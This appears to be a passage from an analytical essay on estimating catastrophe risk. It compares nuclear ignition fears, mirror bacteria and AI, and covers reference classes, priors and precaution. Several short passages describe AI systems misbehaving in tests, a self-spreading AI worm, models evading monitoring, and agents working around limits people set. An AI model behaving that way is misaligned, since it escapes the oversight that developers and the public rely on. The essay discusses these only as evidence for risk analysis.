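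Hans Bethe soon calculated that the losses would be larger, and Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave a fuller calculation in a 1946 report. When they were unsure of a figure, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the ratio fell to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, which is roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb.

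The margin of 1.6 was a worst case, calculated at a temperature no planned bomb could reach. It looks thin beside the Castle Bravo test eight years later, whose designers were wrong by a factor of three, but their figure was a best estimate. The 1946 report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### Mirror life

Since December 2024, biologists have been debating the danger of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might build one in a laboratory.

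In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warn that they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They say nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that doing so would be safe.

All organisms, from bacteria to whales, share the same molecular handedness, so a mirror bacterium clearly fails the similarity test. Records of laboratory leaks and introduced species provide only analogies to it. Regulators have a related problem with synthetic cells in general. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) notes that many existing risk assessment methods depend on lists and categories, which may not suit such cells.

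The conditions test gives the reason to worry, because the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check rely on molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove. *Microbial Primer* describes how these defenses would fail against mirror bacteria. The immune system first detects bacteria by molecular patterns, virtually all of which are handed, so it would probably not detect mirror bacteria. The cells that swallow bacteria also use handed molecules to find, engulf and digest them. Antibodies could in principle attach to mirror molecules, but the body might struggle to start making those antibodies. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally precedes an immune response.

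*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how scientists examined the idea that mirror bacteria could be dangerous before publishing it. In 2019, a workshop of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist present, had recommended mirror bacteria as an exciting project. Kevin Esvelt of MIT later became worried and went to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the idea, and none of them could. The immunologist Timothy Hand first thought that the body can make antibodies against any shape, then realized that the immune system would have trouble earlier, in detecting the bacteria.

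Several of those who changed their minds had worked toward mirror life themselves, so their alarm is better evidence than alarm from people with nothing to lose by raising it. But the authors are a selected group, since scientists who remained unconvinced had little reason to sign.

The table breaks the danger into steps, with evidence from Adamala and colleagues and from their critics.

| Step | Reason to expect it | Reason for doubt |
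|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a mirror bacterium | Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA | Nobody has built even an ordinary living cell from its parts |
| Immune systems fail to stop it | Mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies | Animals can make antibodies against some mirror-form molecules |
| Predators fail to stop it | Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it | Nobody can test this on the whole organism without building it |
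| It finds enough food | Many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness | It could not readily use many common nutrients |

The molecular biologist Ting Zhu focuses on the first step. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, and has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. He proposes waiting to impose restrictions until someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He also questions whether a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system, because the sugar chains in a bacterium are less uniform in handedness than its proteins and might provoke a stronger response.

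AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reports that another critic, a Dr. Perrin, thought the warning in *Science* neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs available. Some evidence supports Perrin on immunity. According to *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, a vaccine produced antibodies against the anthrax bacterium's coat, which is made of a mirror-form amino acid, though the paper expects other important immune responses to fail. On drugs, the evidence favors the warning. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found weaker antibiotic binding in a computer model, without making any mirror organism.

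By 2026 UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, but scientists still disagreed about the threat. One expert quoted in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) took it "not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That suggests the danger is distant, but it doesn't tell us what a mirror bacterium would do. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to thirty years.

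Biologists could examine the danger without any past cases because they had a mechanism whose steps they could check separately. The mechanism shows where people disagree, though it does not supply a probability. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets about 6% for all four. A critic who lowers one of those chances to 10% gets about 1%.

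### AI's three features

Each of AI's novel features, on its own, takes it out of the class of ordinary inventions but puts it in another class that already has members. Employees and palace guards have agency, germs and computer worms copy themselves, and companies have superhuman ability, at least at work that can be divided into parts.

The swap test separates these classes further. A forecaster might reluctantly swap one AI agent for a new employee with the same passwords, but swapping a million copies for a million employees is harder to justify because the copies might all make the same mistake.

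The other two tests give different results for the AI of late 2026 and the AI that pessimists expect. AI's mathematical ability is already beyond that of any person or company, but it may have as little to do with escaping human control as a train's speed had to do with madness. As for conditions, Anthropic could still disconnect the systems that misbehaved in its tests, and AI still needed people to make its chips and electricity. Neither limit would apply to a system that ran on computers its developer did not control and managed its own supply chain. Past records are therefore a better guide to the AI of late 2026 than to such a system.

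Forecasters have weaker theory for AI than for the bomb or mirror life, but better opportunities to experiment. The physicists had an equation for energy losses and the biologists had decades of immunology, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how an AI's goals develop as it becomes more capable. Researchers can test today's AI systems, though, which nobody can safely do with a mirror bacterium.

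### When separate features combine

A pessimist can accept every precedent above and reply that nothing before AI has had all three features at once. That may be true, but it proves little, because even an ordinary invention can look unprecedented if you combine enough of its features. Suppose each feature occurs in one invention in ten, independently of the others. Then only one invention in a thousand has all three, and there is a 90% chance that none of 100 past inventions does. With five such features, the chance is 99.9%.

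The argument holds only if the features interact, with one removing a limit on another. Charcoal burns only as fast as air reaches it, and saltpeter does not burn. Ground together with sulfur, they make gunpowder, which burns much faster than charcoal because the saltpeter supplies oxygen. Mixing sand and sugar has no such effect.

Pessimists can argue that AI's features are more dangerous in combination, because each could weaken a limit that made past examples of the others less dangerous.

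| Precedent | What limited the harm | What could weaken that limit in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal employees and guards | Dismissing the person ended the threat | Copying: other copies would remain |
| Computer worms | Each used fixed methods that defenders could block | Agency: the copies could choose new methods |
| Companies | Their human members could refuse orders | Superhuman ability: AI could replace those members |

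Some evidence already supports the worm row, since no single patch would have stopped the prototype AI worm of June 2026. The other two rows are still mostly conjecture. The features can also conflict. More capable models tend to be harder to copy, identical copies share weaknesses, and copies with different instructions may fight, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's experiment.

Pessimists also identified some of these features before today's AI existed. In 1960 Wiener worried about machines that learn and act quickly, and in 2000 Joy worried about machines that copy themselves. That makes the list less suspicious than one drawn up to fit the latest models. But even though the list is short and its items are old, it is still only a reason to investigate the interactions.

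### Can anything count against the claim?

The essay *But AI is Different* (2026) charges that the novelty claim is self-sealing, meaning that nothing can count against it. If a skeptic says that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the answer is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the skeptic says that a shortage of chips will hold back self-improvement, the answer is that a smarter system would find a way around it. The essay identifies three moves in such replies:

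- placing superintelligence outside every reference class
- assuming that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle
- leaving the future system so vague that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires

*But AI is Different* gives this as the reason why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at either 1% or 50%. That does not follow, because two people who both respond properly to evidence will still disagree if they start with very different estimates and the evidence is weak.

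The essay also argues that because historians still cannot agree on what ended slavery, even with full archives, armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do worse. How well such predictions do depends on the subject. Physicists in the 1940s correctly predicted that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because energy losses are much simpler than societies. A forecast of AI catastrophe involves societies as well as machines, so the essay's warning still partly applies. But an AI agent called Luci pointed out in a comment on the essay that the same uncertainty undermines confident claims that AI resembles past technologies.

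A claim is self-sealing if its defender treats every possible observation as equally likely whether the claim is true or false, which gives each observation a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance that AI's novelty matters, and expects a coming test to catch models evading monitoring with a probability of 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Catching them should raise the pessimist's probability that novelty matters from 50% to 75%, and a clean result should lower it to 33%. Someone who instead treats a clean result as a sign that the models are hiding must, to be consistent, find it reassuring when a test catches them, because both results can't be evidence of danger.

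So pessimists can answer the charge by saying in advance what would change their minds. The table suggests some candidates.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI agents will work around the limits people set | They do so less often as tasks get longer, even when they cannot tell that they are in a test |
| AI copies will spread despite defenders | In realistic test networks, copies keep dying out even as models improve |
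| Superhuman ability will help AI outwit people | Models that surpass mathematicians keep losing to ordinary people at negotiation and strategy |
| AI will behave differently once it has new options | Tests of each generation accurately predict how the next, more capable one behaves |

None of these results would be conclusive, partly because nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over and see whether it does, just as nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium. A pessimist may therefore still worry after a long run of good results, but should worry less as they accumulate.

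Optimists should also list the observations that would change their minds. If someone says that AI is a normal technology but would dismiss any incident short of extinction as a teething problem, no observation could count against their claim until it was too late.

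## Does novelty make catastrophe likelier or only harder to predict?

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander argued about what follows if the pessimists are right that AI falls outside the record of earlier inventions. They agreed that AI would bring radical change and that nobody could foresee much of it. Cowen concluded that people should press ahead. Alexander thought there was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

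### From ignorance to safety

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argues that nobody can predict the long-term results of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction by AI. He also warns that the longer people think about the future, the more pessimistic they can become, because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to picture how all the parts of a good future would fit together.

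The warning is a good reason to discount a vivid story of doom, but a broad outcome can be likely even when every specific way of reaching it is unlikely. If 20 independent problems each have a 1% chance of delaying the commuter's train, the train will be late about 18% of the time.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replied that it is a fallacy to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anyone would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

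Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. One possibility is that human extinction has a very low base rate, but someone could get a very high one by citing the replacement of earlier hominins instead. Another is that extinction is only one of 100 possibilities and so has a 1% chance. But the possibilities are not equally likely, and thinking of 100 more would halve the estimated risk to Earth without affecting the starship. A third is that a danger should be given zero probability until somebody proves it exists. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

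This is somewhat unfair to Cowen, who did not write that AI would be safe. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it, and much of his post discusses what to do rather than what to believe. But he called extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number, and Alexander's complaint that this could mean 1% or 33% is fair.

Cowen has since drawn a different conclusion from ignorance, though about careers and politics rather than extinction. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) told his audience to be broadly agnostic about so large a change and added, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He still expects powerful AI to do more good than harm.

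### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander also claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He is applying the principle of indifference, by which people treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favor any of them. But the probabilities they get depend on how they divide the possibilities.

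| Possibilities for the starship | Chance that the aliens kill everyone |
|---|---|
| They kill everyone, or they don't | 50% |
| They kill everyone, harm some people, ignore us or help us | 25% |
| They kill everyone, or one of 99 other things happens | 1% |

The same problem could affect forecasts of AI. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes that people usually start by assuming that humanity will survive, then consider ways it might die. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider what might save it. They sensibly use this division to examine each route to safety. But if someone applied the principle of indifference, giving every item on a list equal probability, a list of ten ways to die and one way to survive would give a 91% risk, while a list of ten ways to survive and one way to die would give 9%.

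Commenters in an online discussion of Alexander's rule, *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), found a related problem. If someone who claims to know nothing about bloxors gives each of 100 bloxors an independent 50% chance of being greeblic, they are almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic, because the chance of at least 70 is only about 0.004%. Another commenter suggested treating the greeblic share as unknown. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, but the chance that at least 70 are rises to 31%. This solves the problem only because the forecaster has chosen to treat every share as equally likely.

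According to the same discussion, Alexander answers that people should be neutral only about elementary statements, not compound ones. One commenter asks how anyone could tell that a statement is elementary without understanding its words. In any case, the rule would not give a 50% probability of extinction by AI, because that claim is compound. Somebody has to build a dangerous system, the system has to act against people, and people have to fail to stop it.

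Alexander doesn't use 50% for AI either. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he writes that people who find 50% absurd do so because they know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world, that the world has lasted for eons, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. After weighing such things, he puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

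### Mixing two estimates

A forecaster who is unsure whether a base rate applies does not have to choose between trusting it and discarding it. Suppose the record gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, there is a 30% chance that the record does not apply to AI, and catastrophe would have a 10% chance in that case. The formula from Ord and colleagues combines these:

risk = (70% × 0.1%) + (30% × 10%) = 0.07% + 3% ≈ 3.1%

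About 98% of the total comes from the possibility that the historical record does not apply. More historical research would therefore hardly change the total, since doubling the base rate to 0.2% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Now take someone who starts at 95% because of an argument about how superhuman AI would behave. If AI really is new, nobody has tested that argument on such a system, so it may be wrong too. Allowing the same 30% doubt, and the same 10% risk if the argument fails, gives

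risk = (70% × 95%) + (30% × 10%) = 69.5%

The next table varies the 10%.

| Risk if the starting estimate is unsound | Result for someone who starts at 0.1% | Result for someone who starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 67% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 70% |
| 50% | 15% | 82% |

If the fallback figure is 10%, doubt raises every estimate below 10% and lowers every estimate above it. Novelty therefore makes catastrophe seem more likely to an optimist and less likely to an extreme pessimist. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that uncertainty might equally reduce a risk. They agreed that it might in general, but replied that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

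The claim that AI is new gives no reason to set the fallback figure at 10% rather than 0.1% or 50%. A forecaster could base the figure on cases of human agents who turned on their employers, or on an account of how goal-directed systems behave, but each of those is a separate argument with its own weaknesses. The choice of figure matters more for the optimist, whose result in the table varies about 150-fold, while the pessimist's stays between 67% and 82%.

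How much to doubt deductions about an unprecedented system is also a matter of judgment. One reason to doubt them a lot is that historians still cannot agree on what ended slavery. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds the example of Russia's revolutionaries, who argued about the working class and the laws of history but overlooked things he considers far more important to economic development, such as voluntary exchange and entrepreneurship. People who argue about AI may be overlooking something just as important.

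More doubt moves both forecasters' estimates toward the fallback figure of 10%. If the doubt rises from 30% to 60%, the optimist's estimate rises from 3.1% to 6%, and the pessimist's falls from 70% to 44%. With complete doubt, both estimates would be 10%, and neither the record nor the theory would affect them.

Some outcomes are easier to predict than the events that lead to them. A spectator who cannot guess any of Garry Kasparov's moves against a beginner can still predict that Kasparov will win. The spectator can predict this because they know that Kasparov is much better than his opponent and is trying to win. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree partly about whether a future AI would be working against people.

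### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use figures like these at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a forecaster can justify a probability by citing past cases, deriving it from a theory, or relying on personal judgment. Asteroid forecasts can draw on both cases and theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help estimate the size of impact that would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no suitable cases and no adequate theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment.

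Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts put it at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records also can't show whose judgment to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one gets the better score under a standard scoring rule. If they answer the same questions, it would still take roughly 100,000, and the 2022 tournament had 172. A forecaster could therefore say 1% when the truth is one in a million, and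 the error could go unnoticed for an entire career.

As another test, Cowen was challenging people who fear AI in September 2026 to make predictions that investors could use, according to *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias 2026). Yglesias replied that they had mostly given him optimistic advice, such as to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia, and that it had paid off. That is evidence that they understood the growth of AI, but nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction.

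Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. They say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but leave these out because advocates of restrictive policies cite the high estimates.

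They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they say restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction.

A reader rightly commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But that principle is about who has to justify a policy, and is not evidence that the risk is low.

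The probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection would help. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a product. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may be assuming that companies and governments will work hard to reduce it, in which case the low figure is no reason for them to stop.

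### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think that people with little evidence should not commit to a single probability. On their approach, called imprecise probability, a forecaster's belief is a set of probabilities, which in simple cases is a range. Suppose the forecaster with the 0.1% base rate thinks there is a 10% to 50% chance that the base rate does not apply, and a 1% to 20% risk of catastrophe if it doesn't. The overall risk is then between about 0.2% and 10%.

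Alexander thinks a single number is enough. He would give heads a 50% chance on a coin he knew was fair, and also on a coin he knew was biased in an unknown direction. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

A single probability is fine for someone who must bet immediately, but it can mislead someone who has time to learn more. A commenter in the bloxor discussion imagines an adviser who says that a biased coin has a 66% chance of landing heads. After the coin lands tails, the adviser might lower his estimate to 50% if he had seen only one earlier flip, but only to 65% if he had seen 100. A gambler would want to know how many flips he had seen before betting, because waiting for more flips is worthwhile only if they could change the estimate. Likewise, a government has more to gain from research on AI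 if its 3% estimate of the risk could easily move to 0.3% or 30%.

A range of probabilities may not settle a decision. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe but would cost 1% of the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth buying if the risk is above 1%, but a range of 0.2% to 10% includes risks both above and below that. A cautious government could act on the highest figure, but it would then need a reason for setting that figure at 10% rather than 20%. Starting with a range of 0% to 100% would not avoid the problem, because Bayes's rule leaves both of those figures unchanged whatever the evidence, so the range would never narrow.

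### Deciding without a reliable number

A person can be very unsure of a risk and still know that it deserves attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can reasonably disregard it. He compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal, while courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so serious.

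Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the real rate at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial flying's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even the optimist's base rate of 0.1% is 10,000 times higher than that. On Price's principle, the optimist and the pessimist can agree that the risk deserves attention without agreeing on its size.

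The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a decision of this kind in 2026, when he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he joined because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

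Such calculations can justify too much. If any risk of extinction counts, however small, a stranger could demand money by threatening to destroy the world. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Weitzman's theorem, in which rare disasters outweigh everything else, raises a similar one. Price accepts the objection in general but answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That will not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities are little more than guesses. But to set the risk aside on Price's principle, they would have to show that it is tiny, not just that it is unknown.

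Caution has drawbacks too. *My thoughts on AI safety*, on the blog Noahpinion, quotes the writer Gregory Benford's advice to "Never do anything for the first time." It points out that people can imagine a catastrophe from genetic engineering, from video games, or from universal literacy, if educated people have too few children. Humanity would lose a great deal if it gave up inventing things for such reasons. Cowen argues that people cannot keep things as they are anyway, because the calm of recent decades is ending, and that AI could help them deal with other existential threats.

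Price's principle can even count in favor of a new technology. He had earlier applied it to cold fusion, a claimed source of cheap energy that most physicists rejected in 1989. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of that dispute, adds that the harm from wrongly dismissing an idea may be missing something good.

Suppose slowing AI development would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 3.1% to 2.1% but delay medicines that would have cut the risk of a catastrophic pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. Slowing down would still reduce the total risk by 0.6 points. If the medicines would instead have cut the pandemic risk by 2 points, slowing down would increase the total risk by 1 point. Both risks are far too large to ignore by Price's standard, so we can't use his principle to choose between them.

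Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. A government could accept both, because it has many options between ignoring a danger and banning its source, such as funding research, testing new systems and requiring companies to report accidents. A forecaster who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 70% could both support those measures. They would have much more reason to disagree about a worldwide halt, which would cost far more.
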